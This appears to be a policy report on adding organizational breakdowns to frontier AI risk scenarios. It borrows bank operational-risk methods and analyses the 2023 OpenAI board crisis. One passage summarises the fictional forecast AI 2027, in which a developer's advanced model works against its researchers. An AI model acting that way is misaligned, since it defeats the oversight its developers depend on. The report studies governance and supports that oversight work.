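# Building organizational and governance breakdowns into frontier AI developer scenarios

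## Why a scenario should include the company as well as the model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. After a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. A dangerous capability might be giving useful help with making a biological weapon, or breaking into a well-defended network without human guidance. Safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm, can be technical, like a filter that blocks certain requests, or organizational, like a review before release or an officer's power to impose a hold. During a hold, nobody may train the model further, use it internally or release it until some condition is met.

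AI developers judge their safeguards partly through scenario analysis, which means describing a severe but plausible chain of events and assessing how likely it is, how much harm it would do and which safeguards would stop it. A reverse stress test starts from an outcome the company could not accept and works back to the conditions that would produce it. Banks apply both methods to their own staff and procedures as well as to outside shocks. AI developers have mostly used them to examine what a model can do, what it might do unprompted and who might misuse it. In these scenarios, developers assume that the company runs its tests and acts on the results.

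### The same test result, told twice

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can walk a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen.

In the version where the model fails, the company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, checks both and releases it. Three months later someone finds a wording that gets past both, and an attack follows. A reader of this version would want the company to test the filter harder and detect misuse faster.

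Suppose the test result is the same but the company is different. The head of testing asks for a hold, but a rival has just announced a launch for the following week. An executive doubts that a second run, which would take a month, would give the same result, and the company releases the model on schedule with the filter half finished. The attacker no longer needs clever wording. Better tests would not have helped, because the test worked. The outcome depended on who could overrule the head of testing and whether anyone on the board heard about it before the launch.

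A little arithmetic shows what the model-only version leaves out. Take a model that really is dangerous. Let *d* be the probability that testing reveals the danger, and *r* the probability that the company, having seen the result, releases the model anyway without a fix. If the company always releases a model that passes its tests, the probability that the dangerous model goes out unfixed is

(1 − *d*) + *d* × *r*

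A model-only scenario sets *r* to zero. If tests catch 90% of dangerous models, 10% then get through. If the company ignores one alarming result in five (*r* = 0.2), 28% do. Improving the tests until they catch 99% lowers the model-only figure to 1%, but the figure that includes the company falls only to about 21%, and better tests can't bring it below 20%. These numbers are invented, but any *r* above zero sets a floor that better testing can't lower. A developer that never estimates *r* will probably spend its safety budget on improving tests when reducing *r* would help more.

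### Four kinds of organizational breakdown

A company has an organizational breakdown when people or bodies meant to prevent harm cannot or do not prevent it. These breakdowns come in four main kinds.

A company can override or bypass its safety staff. In an override, someone with more authority decides to proceed despite a safety objection or a hold. In a bypass, nobody asks for the safety team's advice, which is less visible because there is no open refusal.

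The company can also lose its key safety staff through resignation, dismissal or reassignment. The tests may still run on schedule afterwards, with nobody left who can interpret an odd result or is willing to sign a refusal.

Race pressure is the push to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival may get ahead. It can weaken safety without anyone acting in bad faith, and often without anyone overruling the testers, because the company can shorten testing before they have found anything to object to.

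Leadership is compromised when leaders' decisions no longer serve the company's stated safety duties, whether because of self-interest, coercion, a hidden aim or corrupted information. This is the awkward case for a scenario writer because the normal remedy for problems lower in the company is to take them to these same leaders.

The four overlap. Race pressure makes overrides more likely, and staff who lose enough arguments tend to leave. Formal authority also settles little by itself. For example, in the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the board dismissed the chief executive, and he was back within a week. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier AI bill, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures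 of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. These insiders were arguing for a cause and did not measure how often oversight fails, but their judgement is still a reason not to assume that *r* is zero.

### What the companies' own frameworks contain

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The paper scores each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gives a written reason for each of the 780 scores.

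The median governance score was 20%, with a range from 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic). The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provisions found among the twelve. The peer ceiling for governance was 75%, the highest of the four groups and the furthest above the median. So when a company lacks a governance provision, a competitor has usually already written one.

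| Governance practice | Across the twelve frameworks | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for deciding whether to proceed | 10 score 50% or more | 75% (six companies) |
| Body or process that can challenge management | 7 score 10% or less | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| Executive risk officer | 8 score 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Risk committee at management level | median 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Internal audit of risk management | 7 score 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
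| Risk committee at board level | 9 score 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |

The pattern in these rows matters more than the averages. Most companies have described how they decide whether to go ahead, but far fewer have described anyone with the standing to challenge those decisions. Even OpenAI, which scored 90% for its internal Safety Advisory Group, allows its leadership to decide without the group's participation.

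According to Stelling and colleagues, only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models. The examples they reproduce concern models and attackers. Meta describes the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and xAI lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon.

All of these scores call for some caution. The researchers read documents and did not observe conduct, so a careless company with a fluent framework can outscore a careful one with a terse framework. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance. The 49% score is for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

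### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

Two sets of rules now refer directly to safety frameworks. One is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing it does not conclusively prove compliance.

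The Code requires signatories to develop an appropriate number of scenarios, in appropriate detail, for each systemic risk they identify, and to base their risk modelling on them. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But the glossary defines these scenarios narrowly, as ones "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". An appendix lists 37 possible sources of such risk: 14 model capabilities, 10 model propensities and 13 features of how a model is configured and used. The list does not include the developer's own management. The nearest entries are poor infrastructure security and the level of human oversight, which the text illustrates with the model's degree of autonomy. The list is open-ended, so a developer could add an organizational source, but it has no duty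 to do so.

The European Commission's Code requires much more on internal governance. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. One set of measures sure to meet the first duty includes having a board committee or independent body oversee the company's handling of systemic risk, and having an executive who monitors risk without also running research or product development. Signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

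Three provisions come close to organizational failure without quite reaching it:

- At least once a year after a model goes on the market, a signatory must assess its adherence to its own framework. It has to record any breaches and the reasons for them, and write a remediation plan if they create a risk of future breaches.
- When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for the chance that mitigations get "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This clause covers safety and security mitigations. The Code's glossary recognizes a separate class of governance mitigations, and the clause omits them.
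- The definition of insider threats names senior management. It concerns hostile operations, however, and the listed countermeasures are things like background checks and isolating models from other systems. An executive who steals a model is covered. One who sincerely believes that it is ready, and releases it too early, is not.

The Code does not require a company to write an organizational scenario, but the annual assessment is probably the best existing place for one, because a company that has to plan against future breaches needs some idea of how they would happen.

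In the United States the nearest equivalent is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The only governance requirement for the framework is that it describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The act does not mention scenarios, but it requires developers to assess catastrophic risk. It defines that risk partly by the developer's conduct (its development, storage, use or deployment of a model), but the harm must come from an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

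SB 53 deals with organizational failure by other means, mostly after it has happened. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation and can report concerns through an anonymous internal channel. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but a report that accuses one of them of wrongdoing need not go to that person. The California Legislature evidently foresaw, at least for this purpose, that leaders might be the problem. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would also have required annual third-party audits of compliance from 2030, but the enacted text does not. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared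 the act with ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

Neither the Code nor SB 53, then, requires a developer to model the failure of its own organization.

### A gap in the research agenda, and an exception

Researchers have also mostly neglected this area. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on five stages of risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and lists the unsolved problems at each. It sorts them into lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of agreed practices. Two of its general findings are relevant to scenarios that include the company. The first is that AI developers' emerging safety practices often diverge from established risk management and may undermine it. The second is that properly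 scoping a risk assessment requires specifying relevant features of the organization as well as the model and its data.

But the paper leaves out the activities that run across all five stages, such as monitoring, review and reporting, which other proposals group together as risk governance. Ziosi and colleagues say they did this to keep the scope manageable, and they may add these activities in later editions. It would be unfair to conclude that they think governance matters less, since they warn that a short list of problems in some area may only mean that the area is poorly understood. Still, the omission leaves a document meant to set the field's agenda without a chapter on how oversight inside a developer breaks down.

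The best-known exception is AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional developer until its researchers find evidence that their most advanced model is working against them. The story then splits into two endings that start with the same model but differ in what a small oversight committee decides. In one, the committee keeps using the model because a Chinese rival is close behind, and in the other it slows down. The story is very weak evidence about real companies, but it is a useful example of how to write a scenario because the outcome depends on a governance decision, and readers can ask who sat on the committee and what would have changed their votes.

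### The case for leaving the company out

Most scenarios cover only the model, for decent reasons. Model behaviour can be tested. The European Commission's Code calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and a team can meet that standard by running the same task hundreds of times with different prompts and safeguards, which is impossible with a board meeting. Scenarios about models also inform testing, because the Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. A scenario about an executive's judgement gives evaluators no comparable test to run.

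Organizational conduct is also hard to see from outside. Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent audits, nobody can tell a company with strong unpublished practices from one that ignores its published ones. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. An outsider can see that lapse, but not how the decision was made or whether anybody objected. Including the company could also make a scenario too broad, since almost any accident can be traced to some manager's choice, and a scenario that blames "culture" gives engineers nothing to fix.

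These objections have much more force against vague scenarios than against specific ones. A model-only scenario implicitly sets *r* to zero, and the difficulty of measuring *r* doesn't justify that. Some of a company's conduct can be counted from its own records, such as how many holds the safety staff requested, how many of those were overridden, and how many days of testing were planned and how many the testers got. The Code provides a benchmark for testing time, since it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These counts will never be as precise as the success rate of an attack on a filter, and the company has some reason to keep them private. The sensible course is to keep the model scenario, with its testable detail, and add the company's decisions as further steps that can fail.

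## How banks build operational-risk scenarios, and what carries over

Banks have written scenarios about their own failings for about twenty years, largely because regulators make them hold capital against such failings. Capital is roughly the money shareholders put in plus the profits the bank kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international rules.

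### What counts as operational risk

The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* (2023) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. This covers losses from a clerk paying the wrong account, a payment system crashing or a data centre flooding. It also covers fines and legal settlements, but not strategic or reputational risk.

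The exclusion of strategic risk probably suits banks, since taking commercial bets is their business and a bad bet doesn't mean a process failed. It suits an AI developer much less well. Suppose testers need six weeks with a new model and get two. If a project manager cut the other four weeks without permission, a process failed and the definition covers it. If the board approved a two-week schedule because a rival was about to launch, every process ran as designed, and the company could classify the decision as strategic risk. The testers miss the same danger either way. A developer that copied the Basel definition could therefore leave out race pressure altogether, along with many overrides, because the person who overrules a tester usually has the authority to do so.

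Banks can partly correct for this. Under guidelines in the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), operational-risk managers should consider strategic and reputational risk "where appropriate", and banks should reassess their operational risk when they launch products, enter unfamiliar markets or change their systems. A scenario can therefore include a decision to grow quickly as a cause of later failures, even though the decision itself doesn't count as a failure. But "where appropriate" leaves managers a lot of discretion, and they may be reluctant to list the board's strategy as a hazard. An AI developer would do better to drop the exclusion and count as a failure any decision that leaves a safeguard unable to work, whoever made it.

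### How the exercise runs

A bank begins with a taxonomy, a standard list of the kinds of things that can go wrong. Without a shared list, two teams can analyse the same risk under different names, or each can assume that the other is covering it. The PRA (2026), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, sets out its expectations in a revision of *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015) that takes effect in January 2027. Scenarios should cover all the Basel event types where relevant, including internal fraud, external fraud, employment practices, dealings with clients, damage to physical assets and system failures. The PRA also wants banks to include probable events that have not happened yet.

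Next, staff gather records of past losses. For each one they note when the event happened, when someone discovered it and when it reached the accounts, because years can separate these dates. They also record near misses and errors that made money, since the same error could lose money if the market moved the other way. A single bank rarely has enough large losses to learn from, so banks pool their records. ORX, an association set up for this purpose, held records of more than 450,000 loss events by mid-2015.

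Staff then take this material to a workshop. According to the Basel Committee, the participants typically include senior management, business managers, operational-risk staff and people from functions such as compliance, human resources and IT risk. They choose an event and work out what could cause it, which controls should stop it and what would happen if those controls failed. These controls are much like an AI developer's safeguards. For each scenario, the PRA expects at least one loss estimate that assumes controls may fail, so a bank can't dismiss a scenario just because it has a control for it.

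The participants then estimate frequency (how often the event might happen) and severity (how much it would cost). The PRA asks for a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence over one year, which means the bank looks for a loss that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in any given year.

That figure is less precise than it sounds. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), banks could use their own models to set their minimum capital for operational risk if their supervisor approved. The Committee has since removed this option. Vormeland, a researcher at the University of Stavanger, reports that banks found it hard to combine numerical data with qualitative judgement in these calculations. UK banks still use scenarios when they assess how much capital they need, but the Prudential Regulation Authority also has its own method and relies on it more when a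 large bank's approach falls short of good practice.

Someone independent then has to challenge the result. Banks do this through "three lines of defence": the business units that take the risks, a separate risk function that challenges them, and auditors who check both. The second line only works if it doesn't report to the people it challenges. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, says it will have specific concerns where operational-risk management reports to a function that also creates the risk, and gives the chief financial officer as a possible example. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety team that reports to the head of product.

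Finally, the relevant committees approve the scenarios, and the bank revises them as its business changes. The PRA's good practices for large firms include comparing the estimates with actual losses over time.

### A worked example: trading losses that a manager hides

All the numbers in this example are invented. A trader on a bond desk takes positions far above the permitted limit and enters false offsetting trades to make them look harmless. The bank has three controls, all of them types that the Basel Committee recommends:

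- A back office, separate from the desk, confirms each trade with the other party.
- Reviewers look into any desk whose profits seem too high for the risk it is supposed to be running.
- Everyone must take two consecutive weeks of leave a year, during which a colleague runs their books and may notice something odd.

In the first draft of the scenario, a junior trader does the hiding. Then someone at the workshop suggests that the desk's manager could do it instead. The manager can tell the back office that a mismatch is a known system fault, attribute the high profits to a good client, and get himself excused from the leave rule. The participants make estimates for both versions.

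| | Trader hides the losses | Manager hides the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | once in 25 years | once in 100 years |
| Back office misses the false trades | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Profit review misses them | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Two weeks' leave reveals nothing | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| All three controls fail | 1 in 200 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance per year of a large hidden loss | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 800 |

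Managers try this a quarter as often as traders, but they account for about six times as much of the risk. Even 1 in 800 is probably too low, because multiplying the three failure rates treats the controls as independent. If the manager's standing defeats all three, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 200 a year. The PRA is wary of the same mistake when banks combine losses, and its good practices let a bank take credit for losses being weakly related only if it has evidence of low correlation.

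The participants estimate severity for two cases. If the bank finds the hidden position within two weeks, the position has reached €400 million, and a 5% fall in the market costs €20 million. If all the controls fail and the position grows to €2 billion, a 15% fall costs €300 million. The participants add €60 million for fines and legal costs, which the Basel definition includes. They add nothing for lost customers, because the definition excludes reputational risk.

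At 1 in 800, the €360 million loss is more likely than the 1 in 1,000 standard, so the bank has to plan for it. The trader's version alone would not have reached that threshold. The second line challenges the estimate of one attempt per century and compares it with cases at other banks. It also recommends that the back office stop taking explanations from the desk's manager. If that brings the back office's failure rate back down to 1 in 10, the manager's version falls to about 1 in 4,000 a year. Better software for matching trades would reduce the risk much less, since the manager could still explain away whatever it found.

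### Why experts get the estimates wrong

Workshop estimates are subjective, and some of the errors are predictable. Participants anchor on past events and on last year's scenarios, which tend to reappear with slightly different numbers. They overestimate the likelihood of events that were recently in the news. They are reluctant to describe very large losses in their own departments because doing so looks like an admission of fault. If they know how their answers will affect the bank's capital requirement, they may also adjust them to reach a result they are comfortable with.

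Banks have remedies for most of these problems. The facilitator can collect written estimates from each person before anyone speaks. In the Delphi technique, the facilitator then circulates the answers and repeats the survey until the estimates settle. Banks can also keep a record of the scenarios that participants considered and rejected, so that a reviewer can see what they left out. The PRA's good practices include trained participants, qualified facilitators, an unbiased selection of loss data and a repeatable procedure.

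Some evidence suggests that bank workshops go beyond the historical record. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a consultation draft, summarizes an international collection of loss data from 2008. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about 20 to 1. Yet the scenarios implied a frequency of large losses that was broadly consistent with the banks' own records, because each scenario has a low probability. Suppose a bank has had five such losses in five years and writes 100 scenarios, each of which it expects once a century. The records and the scenarios then both imply one large loss a year. This is reassuring about estimates for losses that banks suffer fairly regularly, but it is little evidence that estimates for much rarer losses are accurate.

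Staff at an AI developer would probably be more reluctant than bank staff to describe extreme cases. Bank staff can discuss a hypothetical rogue trader without embarrassment, but a workshop on overrides may require a tester to suggest that the chief executive, who is in the room, would overrule her. A larger data set would not reduce this reluctance, but anonymous written estimates and an outside facilitator would.

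### Reverse stress testing

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and works back to what could cause it. A UK rule in the PRA rulebook, dating from 2010, requires the bank to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the bank must address it.

The PRA defines failure here as the point at which the market loses confidence and the bank can no longer carry on its activities. For example, trading partners might refuse to deal with the bank, or shareholders might refuse to put in more capital. This can happen well before the bank exhausts its financial resources.

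A bank's reverse stress test can include governance failures among its causes, but the PRA doesn't require it to. The bank must at least consider every source of risk identified in its wider capital assessment, which includes operational risk. However, the PRA's only examples of causes are the failure of a major trading partner and a serious market disruption, both of which are external. Supervisors also review the bank's governance, its culture and whether its directors are able to do their jobs, but as separate items from the reverse stress test. A bank could probably satisfy the PRA's text with purely external shocks.

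The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, argues that firms should link scenario analysis with reverse stress testing, which would close some of this gap. It says banking crises showed that many firms had underestimated risks such as fraud and improper business practices. A bank that followed this advice could take its hidden-trading scenario and work out how large the loss would have to be before other banks stopped dealing with it.

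Under earlier guidance in the PRA rulebook, senior management or the governing body reviews and approves the test results. This makes sense if the point is to get leaders to act on the results, but it works badly if the leaders themselves are the most plausible cause of failure.

### Where the method fits an AI developer, and where it doesn't

Much of the procedure transfers with little change. A developer can use the four kinds of organizational breakdown to start a taxonomy, assume in each scenario that some safeguards fail, and have someone independent challenge the estimates. This last step would be the biggest change for most companies, since few of the published frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored give anyone real standing to challenge management.

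Developers could easily copy another bank practice, tracking management overrides and approved exceptions. The Basel Committee lists this among the ordinary ways to check that a bank is following its own policies. A developer that kept the same kind of log for holds would have a first basis for estimating *r*, the chance that it ignores an alarming test result.

Banks have hundreds of thousands of recorded losses, whereas AI developers have a short history and no shared database on that scale, and they can't wait for a few catastrophes before calibrating their estimates. Near misses are the best substitute. If a company cut a test short, that is evidence of how it behaves under pressure, even if no harm followed. Developers can also borrow cases from other industries, as long as they explain why the comparison holds. The resulting frequencies will be rough, and a range such as "between 1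 in 20 and 1 in 200 a year" conveys that uncertainty better than a single figure.

A developer should measure severity differently from a bank, by estimating deaths and damage to everyone affected. A bank estimates its own loss, including fines and settlements. But most of the harm from an engineered pathogen would fall on people with no connection to the developer, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If an attack did $500 billion of damage and the developer was worth $50 billion, the bank's method would capture at most a tenth of the harm. The developer's reverse stress test should also start from harm to the public rather than the collapse of its own business, since the company might well survive the catastrophe.

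Bank data also age more slowly. Under the old internal-model rules, banks generally needed at least five years of loss records, a period that covers several generations of AI models. An annual review is too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months. A better schedule would follow the Basel Committee's guidelines on change, which call for banks to reassess risk whenever they introduce a new product, process or system. A developer could do the same for each major model, and also after a reorganization or the departure of a senior safety officer. The organizational half of a scenario may stay accurate longer than the technical half, because who can overrule the head of testing often stays the same for several models in a row.

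The most serious mismatch is the capital buffer. A bank that estimates a loss of €360 million can hold enough capital to survive it, which is much of the estimate's purpose. An AI developer's reserves can't absorb a pandemic, and although insurance or a compensation fund might pay some of the victims, it would not undo the harm. A developer's scenario therefore has to lead to a change in how the company works, such as a new reporting line, a longer minimum testing period or a hold that executives can't lift alone.

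A developer can't simply adopt the banks' tolerance for failure. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a loss that exceeds one bank's capital may be acceptable. But if twelve developers each ran that risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 11%.

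## Turning the 2023 OpenAI board crisis into scenario material

AI developers have no shared database of past failures like the one banks use, so they have to get more out of each case. The best-documented case is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Several of the people involved have since testified about it under oath. They disagree on many points, and if a scenario writer picks the most dramatic version, a sceptical executive can easily dismiss the scenario.

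It helps to fill in the same record for every episode. This report's record has nine fields: the trigger, the formal powers, the actual powers, who knew what, the pressures, the timing, the safeguard that failed, what ended the episode, and the quality of the evidence. Formal powers are those granted by the company's rules, while actual powers are what people turned out to be able to do, regardless of the rules.

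### From the first complaints to the new board

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still governed the whole company, including the part that took outside investment. On the day of the dismissal, the board said in a statement that most of its directors were independent and that the independent directors held no shares (OpenAI, 2023). This arrangement was meant to let them put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

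Some directors felt that Altman did not keep them informed. Helen Toner, an independent director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Shivon Zilis, also on the board then, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with directors (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

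Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, had complaints of his own. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which reproduces parts of his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, is the most detailed inside account. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Then three directors left during 2023, leaving six: Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Removing Altman required four votes, so the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) could not do it without Sutskever.

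After Sutskever shared his concerns with these three, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for supporting material. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He sent it by self-deleting email because he worried it would leak.

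On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Its public reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. The statement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and the board predicted a seamless transition.

Brockman resigned the same day. By Sutskever's account, the directors spoke that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late on Sunday, Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $13 billion in investment, said that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new team of AI researchers, as Fortune (2023) reported.

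On Monday about 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. In the end, 745 of about 770 employees signed, or 97%. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and he was back five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In messages to staff that OpenAI published, Altman announced a new initial board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman also told staff that the company had not lost any employees.

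### What the review and the trial added

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes.

According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its broad discretion and did not expect to destabilize the company. But the board had moved on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".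 Altman then rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors, and OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

The trial arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the non-profit mission. His lawyers used the 2023 dismissal to attack Altman's honesty, so the witnesses had to discuss it in detail.

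Toner testified that there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board's pre-release review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. But she also said she had wanted Altman to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation and had feared "the company completely blowing up". Sutskever remembered her role differently, testifying that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to a report of the trial carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

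Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

The case ended in the trial court on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so a scenario writer can't cite the verdict as proof that Altman was or wasn't honest with the board. Even a ruling on the merits would mainly have concerned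 the company's non-profit mission.

### How to weigh accounts that conflict

Tracing each claim back to whoever witnessed the event can show that two apparent sources are really one. Sutskever devoted a section of his memo to the claim about the safety board, and Murati testified to what appears to be the same episode, but Sutskever had heard the story from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

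Counting Murati twice inflates a writer's confidence in the claim. Suppose the writer starts by thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, and judges that Murati would be four times as likely to testify this way if it were true than if it were false. Her testimony brings the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the writer then treats Sutskever as a second, independent witness of the same quality, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. Even if the claim is true, it only shows that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' advice, not that the model skipped its review.

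Nearly all the witnesses have a stake in the outcome, and the record should list those stakes. Murati now runs a rival company. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Altman was defending his job. The two directors who oversaw the WilmerHale review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever founded a competitor in 2024, but he still has a financial interest in OpenAI and thinks it is probably paying his legal fees. Their testimony is still usable, but admissions that hurt the witness deserve extra weight. For example, Sutskever calls the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced", even though he was on the board and voted for the dismissal.

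Documents from the time are usually more reliable than memories, but mainly as evidence of what their writers wanted to say. In its statement of 17 November, for example, the board referred to a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale and Sutskever both contradict that.

Writers also need to check what a finding covers. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately gave the board's reasons. This finding concerns what the directors believed, and the published summary leaves open whether Altman had in fact misled them.

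Each entry in the record can then carry one of four labels. An entry is *agreed* if people on opposing sides accept it, *supported* if at least two independent sources back it, *claimed* if only one does, and *unknown* if nobody in a position to know has commented on it. A writer can build a scenario on agreed and supported entries. Claimed entries are better used in variants of the scenario, where the writer states that they are assumptions.

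| Field | Entry for November 2023 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Directors stopped trusting what Altman told them | Agreed; whether they were right is disputed |
| Formal powers | Four of six directors could remove the chief executive | Agreed |
| Actual powers | Staff could leave together, and Microsoft could hire their leaders | Agreed |
| Who knew what | Four directors knew of the plan; Altman and key stakeholders had no warning | Supported |
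| Pressures | Possible collapse of the company; a pending share sale that valued it at $86 billion | Supported; how much each one counted is unknown |
| Timing | Five days from dismissal to return, after a shortened process | Agreed |
| Safeguard that failed | The board's power to dismiss the chief executive | Agreed that it did not hold; the reason is disputed |
| What ended it | The board rehired Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left | Agreed |
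| Quality of the evidence | Sworn but interested witnesses, and a summary of an unpublished review | Good on the sequence of events, weak on motives |

### Three readings of the same week

Many people think the board had a legitimate power and lost it to staff and investors. WilmerHale's finding that the board acted within its discretion supports this view. The vote count does too, because four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left, and three of them still formed a majority when Sutskever changed sides. No rule forced those three to give in. They gave in after Microsoft's offer and the staff letter, more than three months before any review reached a conclusion about Altman's conduct.

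But giving in may also have been the right decision. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. The directors may have concluded that a wrecked company would do nothing for safety, particularly if most of its researchers carried on the same work at Microsoft.

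A less flattering reading is that the board acted hastily on thin evidence. The memo included claims that Altman and Brockman had been forced out of earlier jobs, which Sutskever had heard from Murati and never checked. He had suggested in the memo that directors talk to particular colleagues, but he did not recall discussing this with them. WilmerHale's findings on the shortened timetable also support this reading. This is the best-supported criticism of the board, since it is backed by both the company's review and one of the directors who carried out the dismissal.

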